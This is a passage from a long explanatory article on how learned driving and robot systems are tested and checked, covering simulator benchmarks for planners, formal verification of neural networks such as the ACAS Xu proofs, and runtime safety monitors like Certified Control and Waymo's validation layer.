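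A readable list therefore shows engineers what one decoder extracted from the sensor data. They can still use it to check a finished trajectory, because a path that passes through a listed cyclist is wrong whatever information the planner used.

### Predicting a driver and being one

Companies rarely publish tests that compare designs under equal conditions, so most of the controlled evidence comes from simulators. Researchers score planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner produces a trajectory for each recorded scene, but the recording continues as the human drove it. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's trajectory, so later scenes depend on the planner's earlier outputs.

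*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared hand-written and learned planners in both ways. The tests used 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Every planner had a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so perception did not affect the results.

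Their own written planner, PDM-Closed, extends IDM. It combines five target speeds with three sideways offsets to produce 15 candidate trajectories. It simulates each one for four seconds, assuming other road users keep a constant velocity, then scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If the best one would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. After a failure, an engineer can read all 15 scores and see why the planner chose the trajectory it did.

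| Planner | Kind | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Written | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Written, with learned corrections | 84 | 92 |

The best open-loop planner, PDM-Open, predicted the human driver's path from the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, without receiving the positions of other cars. In closed loop, its small errors accumulated until it could leave the road.

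PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without any change in how the car drives. It adds a network to PDM-Closed that corrects only the trajectory points more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

The comparison favours hand-written planners in some ways. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own, and it never changes lanes, which barely lowers its score on this benchmark. It was also given exact object positions, so it had none of the perception errors a real car would face. The result is evidence about planners that receive accurate data through an interface, but it is weak evidence about a network that works from camera images.

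Learned planners have since caught up on those scenarios. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects published scores. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92.1 and CaRL, a planner trained by trial and error, scores 90.6. Another learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scores 82.8 alone and 92.9 when rules refine its output. On a harder set of scenarios, it scores 69.2 alone and 82.0 with the rules, while PDM-Closed scores 75.2. Researchers built that set from scenarios that PDM-Closed handles poorly, so its results are weaker evidence about hand-written planners in general.

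Some newer systems explicitly divide driving between a rule-based planner and a learned one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes one that generates PDM's rule-based candidate trajectories at each step and switches to a learned planner only if all the candidates score zero. After a failure, an engineer could at least tell which planner was driving.

### One perception system, seventeen planners

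Look also ran a test closer to the dispute between the companies. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, produces readable lists of objects, forecasts and maps of the drivable area, but its learned planner uses the internal vectors behind them. Look froze the model and replaced only its planner with 16 textbook methods that used just the readable outputs, the car's own motion and a navigation command. All the planners sent six points to the same controller.

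The tests used HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as photorealistic scenes and inserts other cars. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher, and the other seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, a gain of 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4. That planner searches for a path that the car can physically follow, then optimises the motion along it.

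Most of the improvement came from ordinary situations. UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner hit one in 13. There was no gain against cars that deliberately steered at the vehicle.

Choosing the best of 16 planners on the same scenarios used to score it inflates its score somewhat. But Look did no tuning on HUGSIM, and a second planner of a similar type gained 9.0 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The readable outputs evidently contained enough information to drive better than UniAD did. This is evidence against a strong version of the argument that interfaces lose too much information, though only for one fairly old model.

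The test also provides evidence that a system's readable output can be good enough to drive on even when its plan leads to a crash. UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of those scenarios, the best textbook planner completed the route using outputs of the same perception network, and Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner. The cause of the other 151 remains open, since a textbook planner can fail for reasons unrelated to perception. The comparison is also inexact because the two planners' cars saw different images once their paths diverged.

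A learned system, the 2026 model WA-JEPA, still has the best score on these scenarios, with 44.9 against 41.8 for the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA differs from UniAD in perception as well as planning, so the result doesn't show that removing an interface caused the improvement.

### Good scores and failed turns

Benchmark scores had risen steeply by 2026. Bench2Drive runs cars over 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with game-like graphics, and multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty for every infraction. A car that completes a route but hits one vehicle scores 60. UniAD averages about 46 and succeeds on 16% of routes. In one run, the planner in *MOVER* (2026) scored 96.61 and succeeded on 90% of routes (198 of 220).

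Researchers have also improved learned planners by adding a stage after them. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports a gain of 13.63 points for an older planner, VAD, and a drop in collisions from 117 to 97. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the term that rewards progress cut collisions from 10 to 2 but also cut completed routes from 22 to 15, so a low collision count can simply mean that the car is making little progress.

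Open-loop tests have improved too. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant relationship between a model's average distance from the human path and its closed-loop score. UniAD had the smallest distance of seven models but the second-lowest driving score. However, NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that checks trajectories for collisions, road edges and progress, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight models are a small sample, and agreement on their order doesn't guarantee that a model with a high NAVSIM score can drive.

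Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *LaWanle* how large the remaining gap between planning and driving can be. They collected 269 turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. On NAVSIM, four leading models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When the same models had to drive the turns, they passed only 9 to 68%, even under a more lenient rule. In most failures, the car left the road or never took the turn, and traffic was not the cause.

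To find out why, they intervened in the simulation. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail 18 to 32% of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the car was rotated toward one particular side. They then reran turns that the models had failed, rotating every plan by the car's heading error, which was typically only a degree or two. With this correction, one model passed 7 of 10 turns, another passed 9 of 19, and a group of three passed 20 of 42. When the plans were rotated by the same angles in random directions, the models still failed almost all of these turns.

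Each of those plans was a readable list of points on the road. An engineer looking at one would probably have found it reasonable, because an error of one degree is hard to see and does no harm until the car has followed a series of such plans. The experiments showed where the fault was but not what inside the models made the correction too small.

Further training could reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping network that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training it further on recorded human driving raised the pass rate to 51%. They then let the network drive, labelled each position it reached with a path back to the lane, and trained it on those examples, which raised the rate to 76%. The network also improved in two simulators not used for training, though it still failed about half the turns there. So engineers can repair an end-to-end system without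 knowing which internal quantity was wrong, but they have to retest the whole system to see what else the repair changed.

The paper also cites NavSafe-∞, a benchmark of 28 kinds of dangerous event. The best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62% of cases, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%. Rule-based planners often receive exact object positions in simulators. If this one did, part of the gap comes from differences in perception.

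### What fleet records can show

Waymo has the most experience on real roads, with over 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026. In December 2025, when the total was well over 100 million, Waymo claimed that its cars had fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. If the company's figure is accurate, it is strong evidence that the service is safer than human driving where it operates.

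The figure is not evidence for one architecture over another, because it describes a car with cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, running in areas that Waymo selected and gradually expanded. Tesla's robotaxis, which began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, use only cameras. If one fleet had fewer crashes than the other, the reason could be the sensors, the streets, the supervision or the software. To isolate the effect of the architecture, someone would have to hold the rest constant, as Look did in simulation.

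Waymo's software has also moved from many specialised models to fewer large ones. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the junkoyoshidaparis newsletter that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle". He said any claim that the old safety data still applied would be suspect.

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence. To show that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, a company would therefore need about 300 million miles without one. If it had to start counting again after changing its architecture, even as many miles as Waymo has driven to date would be too few. Measuring how often an individual part fails, such as how often the perception module misses a cyclist, takes far fewer miles, but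 the part has to be separately testable.

Safety rules let companies choose the architecture. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document their safety concept, undergo an audit and pass tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a 2021 order from the road safety agency NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. None of these rules requires a readable list of objects or bans a single network that maps camera images to steering.

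A company with a modular car can support its safety case with separate tests of perception, prediction and planning. Agarwal concedes that end-to-end systems are difficult to validate under current frameworks because they lack boundaries between modules. A company that uses one therefore has to rely more on simulation and road tests of the complete car.

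## What can be proved about a network's outputs?

Road tests and simulations only sample the situations a car can meet, so a fault in an untested situation may stay hidden however many miles a fleet drives. Formal verification is meant to cover every input in a stated set. Engineers first write a specification, such as "if the gap is under 20 metres, the car brakes". A program called a verifier then looks for a mathematical proof that the network meets it. The verifier may instead find a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the specification, or run out of time before finding either.

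### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one output *y*:

*h* = max(0, *x*₁ − 2*x*₂)

*y* = 3 − *h*

Suppose the specification requires *y* to be at least 2. Nobody can try all the inputs, because there are infinitely many. The simplest kind of proof uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. *x*₁ lies between 0 and 1, and 2*x*₂ lies between 0 and 2.
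2. Their difference is therefore at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.
3. The max operation turns negative values into 0, so *h* lies between 0 and 1.
4. *y* therefore lies between 2 and 3.

This proves that the specification holds for every input. If the specification had required *y* to be at least 2.5, the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 would be a counterexample, since it gives *y* = 2.

Interval bounds are often too wide because they ignore how quantities depend on each other. If an input *x* is between −1 and 1, each term in the sum max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put the sum between 0 and 2. But the two terms are never both positive, so the sum never exceeds 1. A verifier can prove this by splitting the input range at zero. In each half, one of the terms is always 0, so the upper bound is 1.

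Many verifiers also use linear bounds, which limit each quantity by a linear formula in the inputs instead of a fixed number. If one node holds *x* and another holds −*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1, the formulas cancel when added and give a sum of exactly 0, whereas interval bounds only place the sum between −2 and 2.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. A ReLU, the operation max(0, ·), either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

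### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They found that they could replace the table with 45 small networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that an early prototype of these networks gives sensible advice.

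Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

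One specification requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score in certain head-on encounters. It applies whenever the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, while the aircraft itself is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

The verifier, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, a situation that breaks the specification. It extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then corrects the mismatch. It splits the problem into a ReLU's two cases only after correcting that ReLU five times. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. If no case has a solution,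 no counterexample exists and the specification holds.

The results were as follows, with one test per network:

| Specification | Tests | Proved | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Head-on intruder: the advice is not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
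| Slower intruder ahead, flying away: the advice is not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two other checks for consistent advice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

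In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out in 5. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours altogether.

Katz and colleagues report that 35 of the 36 failures, those in the second row, were later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The specification was stricter than necessary in these cases. The other failure was a real fault, in which the network's output for an input did not match the original table, and the plan was to retrain that network.

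The head-on proof is also limited, because it establishes that the network won't call this situation clear but not that the aircraft will avoid each other. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart at the same height would meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly change an aircraft's path in that time. A proof that the aircraft avoid each other would also have to include their motion, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

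Rounding leaves a smaller gap in the proofs themselves. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### Why both ends need a meaning

People had defined the network's inputs and outputs, so the proof could treat everything in between as plain arithmetic, and nobody had to know what any of the 300 ReLUs stood for. "1,500 to 1,800 feet" is a condition on a named input, and "clear of conflict does not have the lowest score" is a condition on named outputs.

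If the output were a latent representation instead, a verifier could still prove, for example, that its third component stays below 2, but nobody could say whether that made the aircraft safe. Proofs about systems with learned decoders are still possible if the final command has a defined meaning, such as a joint angle. A verifier can then treat the network and its decoder as one longer network and put bounds on the command. Including the decoder makes verification harder without making the specification harder to write.

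### The condition nobody can write

When a network's input is a camera image, the difficulty is in specifying the input. A steering angle or brake command still has a meaning, so engineers can state the required output, for example "brake at half strength or more". They would like to require this whenever the image shows a pedestrian. But a camera image is a list of brightness values, and no known formula picks out exactly the lists that show a pedestrian, since such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) gives correct classification of pedestrians as an example of a property that is impossible to specify formally.

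In a modular system, engineers can write the condition over the list of detected objects. For the driving formula in the cyclist example, a condition can be proved by hand. At 10 metres per second, with the same settings as before, the acceleration is 1 − 0.41 − (20/*s*)², where *s* is the gap in metres. For any gap of 20 metres or less, the last term is at least 1, so the car slows by at least 0.41 m/s². But *s* is the gap recorded in the list, so the proof still holds if the list wrongly puts the cyclist at 40 metres and the car speeds up towards her.

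Local robustness is one specification that applies directly to images. A person labels a photo, and the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label after any small change to the pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. One of them labelled 83.5% of its test photos correctly, and the proof succeeded for 66.0% of the photos when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5% with changes of up to 8/255.

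These proofs cover infinitely many images, but each one looks almost the same as a photo that somebody has already labelled. A new photo of a pedestrian, standing somewhere else in a different coat, differs from the labelled photo by far more than a few brightness steps, so the proofs don't cover it.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

The main way around the problem is to state the condition in terms of the scene and compute the pixels from the scene. An engineer who puts a pedestrian in a simulated scene knows that the image contains one. Serrano and colleagues mention a language for describing scenes that a simulator then renders. However, the simulator produces one image at a time, so this method gives a set of passes and failures rather than a proof. A proof requires a formula for the camera that the verifier can apply to a whole range of scenes at once.

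Researchers have used geometry to calculate bounds on what a camera can see while an aircraft lands on a runway or a car keeps its lane. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, say that this approach works well in such structured settings but works poorly elsewhere.

Serrano and colleagues trained an image generator to stand in for a car's camera. Its two inputs are the car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to the marking. People can interpret these latent variables because the researchers chose them before training. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images to draw the matching view at 16 by 16 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Joining the two gives a single network from a known distance to an estimated distance, so the specification can require the estimate to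 be within 0.25 of the true distance without mentioning pixels.

The possible distances and angles were divided into 400 cells. For each cell, the verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer, and the combined results map where the estimate can be trusted. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can identify the situation without interpreting a picture.

Two variables can't describe everything in a picture. In a second experiment, some lane markings had a gap, and the generator received extra inputs that it learned to use in training. Other generators learn to use random noise in the same way, which makes their images more varied. One of the tasks Ladner and colleagues describe joins such a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has 203,000 parameters and four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading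 error, and two noise values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings.

The noise makes proofs harder. Nobody knows which noise values correspond to views that the real camera could produce, so the verifier has to allow all of them. Geng and colleagues therefore removed the noise, so their deterministic world model generates exactly one image for each state of the system. With the same starting conditions and verifier, the noisy generator gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as the deterministic model's.

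### Twenty steps with a camera in the loop

Geng and colleagues also followed the system over time instead of checking a single output. They begin with a box of possible starting states, for example a range of distances and a range of speeds, and repeat the same four steps:

1. The generator turns the box of states into bounds on every pixel of a 96-by-96 image.
2. The controller, a network with about 37,000 parameters, turns these into bounds on the action.
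3. The equations of motion turn the states and actions into a box that contains every possible next state.
4. This box becomes the starting point for the next step.

After 20 steps, the verifier checks whether the specification holds, or fails, throughout all the boxes. If it can establish neither, it splits the starting box and tries again. Geng and colleagues split along the variable that most changes the controller's actions in a quick simulation. This matters for quantities that a single image doesn't show, such as a cart's speed, which affects the cart's position in every later image.

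They tested three standard control exercises and a car in the CARLA simulator that had to stop close behind a standing vehicle without hitting it. The share of starting states that remained undecided after a fixed computing time (400 seconds for the first two tasks and 800 for the others) was:

| Task | Interval bounds, even splits | Linear bounds, even splits | Linear bounds, guided splits |
|---|---|---|---|
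| Drive a weak car up a hill | 27.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Swing up a pendulum | 100% | 22.7% | 4.3% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 100% | 27.5% | 8.2% |
| Brake behind a vehicle | 89.1% | 87.2% | 55.6% |

"Decided" includes starting states from which the verifier proved that the system fails, so these figures are not safety rates. In the braking task, the one most like a real application, the verifier left more than half of the starting states undecided, even though the images are small and nothing else moves in the scene. On average, about 70 to 80% of the excess width in the bounds came from the image and controller, and the rest came from the equations of motion.

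### Does the proof only move the trust?

Geng and colleagues accept that their certificates hold only for the system with a learned image generator, not for the one with a real camera. A sceptic could say that these proofs achieve little, because engineers, who did not trust the controller, now have to trust the generator instead.

Let *P* be the real camera, *G* the generator and *C* the controller. The verifier proves a property of *C*(*G*(*s*)) for every state *s*, such as "the brake command is at least 0.6", but engineers want to know about *C*(*P*(*s*)). If they could show that the two commands never differ by more than 0.05, the proof would also apply to the real camera, with a guaranteed brake command of at least 0.55.

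Nobody has shown this. In the braking task, Geng and colleagues found that the commands for real and generated images differed by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average is low, but it would be the same if the car braked fully on one generated image in forty and not at all on the matching real one, with identical commands for the other pairs. They also compared whole runs from 20 starting states. The braking runs differed by 4.5% of the range of possible states, while runs in the other three tasks differed by less than 1%.

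The generator also depends on the controller, because Geng and colleagues trained it partly to make the controller act as it does on real images. When they gave this goal too much weight, the images became several times less accurate, although the controller's actions stayed about right. A generator tuned to one controller may mislead engineers about the next one, so they would have to test the generator again after retraining the controller.

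Even so, the sceptic's argument goes too far, because the remaining question is narrower than the original one. Engineers can take a picture from a known distance and angle and compare the controller's response to it with its response to the generated image. They only have to cover the few variables that describe the scene, and they don't have to wait for a dangerous situation to arise.

Relying on a counterexample takes even less trust, because engineers can test it directly. If the verifier reports that the estimate fails at a certain distance and angle, they can put the car there and check. If the estimate does fail, the fault is real, however poor the generator is. If it doesn't, they have found a fault in the generator. A proof can't be tested this way because it covers infinitely many states.

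The more serious limitation is that a proof covers only images the generator can draw. A lane marking takes two variables, but a generator for pedestrians would need variables for position, posture, clothing, lighting and whatever hides part of the body. "A pedestrian is in the image" would then mean that the generator was set to draw one, so the proof wouldn't cover a person in a costume that the variables can't express. Each extra variable also makes the proof take more computation, because halving a box along every side gives 16 pieces with four variables and 1,024 with ten.

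### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Ladner and colleagues report the latest results of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers work on the same networks under time limits. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The ACAS Xu specifications are still among the tasks, now with a limit of about two minutes each.

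The 94% is a share of the tasks, not of the networks people use. People who propose a set of tasks also choose networks and limits that seem feasible. Almost a third of the tasks (1,080) come from a single set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. A deliberately simple verifier, which looks for a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of all tasks.

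The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how difficult a verification task is. Some VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's values nearly fixed. Architecture also affects difficulty. One set of tasks uses two vision transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which their proposers kept small because transformers are hard to verify. SmolVLM2-2.2B, the model behind one of the robot systems described earlier, has about 16 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

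Harder tasks are common. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to answer each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be verifiable. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the questions about the network with the most timeouts.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one tool, 58 from another and one from the winner. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One set of tasks therefore contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find.

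The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Such a record is good evidence that a verifier works, but a competition tests only a sample of cases. The organisers eventually want every verifier to output its full proof, so that a separate program can check each step, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. Engineers could then rely on a verdict without trusting the verifier or whoever wrote it.

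## Can a separate checker catch a bad output before it takes effect?

A runtime checker checks only the output the network has just produced, whereas a proof about the network has to cover a whole set of inputs in advance. Engineers can therefore use a runtime checker even when the network is far too large for a verifier. The network outputs a trajectory or a movement, and the checker accepts it, rejects it or replaces it with something safer. Safety then depends much less on the network than on the checker, the sensors and the brakes, which engineers call the trusted base.

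### Checking a stopping distance

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so its stopping distance is

*v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a broken-down truck in its lane. Its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A network plans a new trajectory every half second. The checker accepts a plan only if the car could still stop before the truck after following the plan for that half second.

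1. The truck is 55 metres ahead, and the plan is to hold the speed. After half a second, 45 metres will be left. This is more than 40, so the checker accepts the plan.
2. The truck is now 45 metres ahead, and the new plan again holds the speed. This would leave only 35 metres, so the checker rejects the plan and brakes immediately. The car stops 5 metres short of the truck.

Braking still worked in the second step because the checker had ensured in the first step that it would. The check also didn't depend on why the network's output was to keep going.

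The checker needs four defined quantities. The planned path comes from the network's output, which has to be in metres or convertible to metres. The speed comes from wheel sensors. The braking rate is an engineering assumption about the brakes, tyres and road. The distance to the truck comes from perception software, which is usually another network.

The check depends on these numbers being accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the truck at about 6 m/s. If perception overestimates every distance by 10 metres, the checker accepts one more plan than it should, brakes with 35 metres left, and the car hits the truck at about 7 m/s.

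Aircraft engineers have used similar arrangements for decades. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In a general version called Simplex, the complex controller stays in charge only in states from which the simple one could recover. But Simplex assumes that both controllers receive correct information. In a self-driving car, interpreting the sensor data is harder and more error-prone than controlling the car.

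### Making the main system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues were initially attracted to the remedy of giving the checker its own, simpler perception, but decided against it. They argue that such a checker can't meet all three of their requirements. They want a checker to be verifiable, meaning small enough to prove correct; tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when necessary; and sensitive, meaning it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions.

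Suppose a checker brakes the car whenever at least 10% of the lidar points come back from close by. It will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view, but if engineers lower the threshold, the car will brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would solve both problems, but it would probably be too complex to verify. This argument rests on examples and is not a proof. Jackson and colleagues also accept that imperfect checkers are still useful. Automatic emergency brakes, for instance, may act too late to prevent a crash but can make it less severe.

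Their own design, Certified Control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a Lean proof. The main system must provide a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The main system can choose which readings to include but can't invent any, because the sensor digitally signs each one.

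For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor, as they call their checker, makes three checks:

- No point is closer than the stopping distance.
- The points reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from top to bottom.
- The gaps between neighbouring points never exceed a set limit.

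Say the limit is 20 centimetres and a branch half a metre wide lies across the lane, closer than the stopping distance. If the main system includes the points where the laser hit the branch, the first check fails. If it leaves them out, the third check fails because the evidence has a half-metre hole. Snowflakes are small, so the main system can leave out their points without making large holes, unless the snow is very heavy. The main system handles the complicated task of recognising snow, which keeps that task outside the trusted base.

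The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's part, though 2,064 of those belonged to general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification, and that no obstacle taller and wider than the permitted gaps can be closer than the stopping distance.

They also tried it on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when the way was clear. When they altered the main system to wrongly discard the cables as snow, the monitor rejected the certificate. They did not report how often the monitor was right, and the sensor did not yet sign its readings, so the trial shows only that the idea can work.

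The guarantee is also narrow. A tall, very thin object can fit between the points, and a paper bag leaves the same hole as a rock. The monitor may stop the car on a clear road because a bug kept the main system from assembling good evidence. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but concede this is a problem when stopping is itself risky.

Cameras provide weaker evidence, because a pixel alone doesn't show distance. In another test, the researchers marked a lane with two lines of tape, one on the floor and one on a raised platform. The lines looked like an ordinary lane to the camera. A monitor that also required lidar points on both lines to lie at ground level rejected the lane, but it had to rely on the main system's calculation of where the ground was.

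The approach assumes that the main system provides evidence for its decisions. An end-to-end network that outputs only a steering angle provides none. Engineers could add a separate program to select the lidar points, since valid evidence can come from any source, but this would not work for a car that has only cameras.

### Waymo's validation layer

In its August 2026 post, Waymo describes a separate validation layer onboard its robotaxis that monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. The layer is meant to stop any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says it enforces "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". The company also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques like reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

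Both descriptions can be true, and Waymo's description fits two possible designs. In the first, the car follows a hard constraint such as "do not enter the junction on red", but a network estimates whether the light is red. In the second, a network gives the whole trajectory a risk score, and the car blocks any trajectory whose score is too high. Only the blocking would be hard in the second design, and the layer could miss a dangerous trajectory just as any other network could.

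Waymo does not disclose in the post how the layer is built, how often it intervenes, or how many of its interventions are unnecessary. It calls the layer independent but does not say whether the layer has its own perception. The company had said in 2025 that it checks plans using object descriptions from the driving model itself. If the layer has no other source, it would miss any pedestrian absent from those descriptions.

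### Learned verifiers for robot arms

Robot researchers train networks to judge whether the next half second of a gripper's movement will help get a soft toy onto a plate, because there is no formula for this as there is for stopping distance.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and sorts them by the source of their judgment: people, written rules, trained networks, or signals that the robot's own model already computes. It finds that judgments take less time and fewer resources as their source gets closer to the model under test, but it also becomes harder to establish that a high score means success.

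Many recent systems sample a few candidate actions from a vision-language-action model (VLA) and score them with a learned verifier. The robot then carries out the action with the highest score. The VLA itself doesn't change.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained such a verifier, HDH, on a robot's own successes and failures. For each candidate set of eight movements, HDH estimates the probability that the robot will eventually succeed if it makes them and then carries on as usual. In training, every movement in a failed attempt counts as part of a failure, even if only the last one went wrong.

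Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, tried to reduce this problem. At most moments, such as when the arm is moving through empty space, the candidates are nearly the same and the choice hardly matters. Just before a grasp, they can differ a lot. DIVER measures how widely the candidates are spread in the VLA's internal representation and gives each moment a training weight of

*w* = exp(*βu*),

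where *u* is the number of standard deviations by which the spread at that moment differs from the average for the attempt, and *β* is a setting. With *β* = 1, a moment one standard deviation above the average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one.

Both groups used the VLA π0.5, a successor to π0, for these results:

| Verifier | Tasks | Candidates | Success without verifier | Success with verifier |
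|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDH | 4 simulated (LIBERO-10) | 2 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| HDH | 3 on a real arm | 2 | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DIVER | 18 simulated (RoboCasa) | 16 | 43.1% | 54.7% |
| DIVER | 4 on a real arm | 16 | 58.3% | 71.9% |

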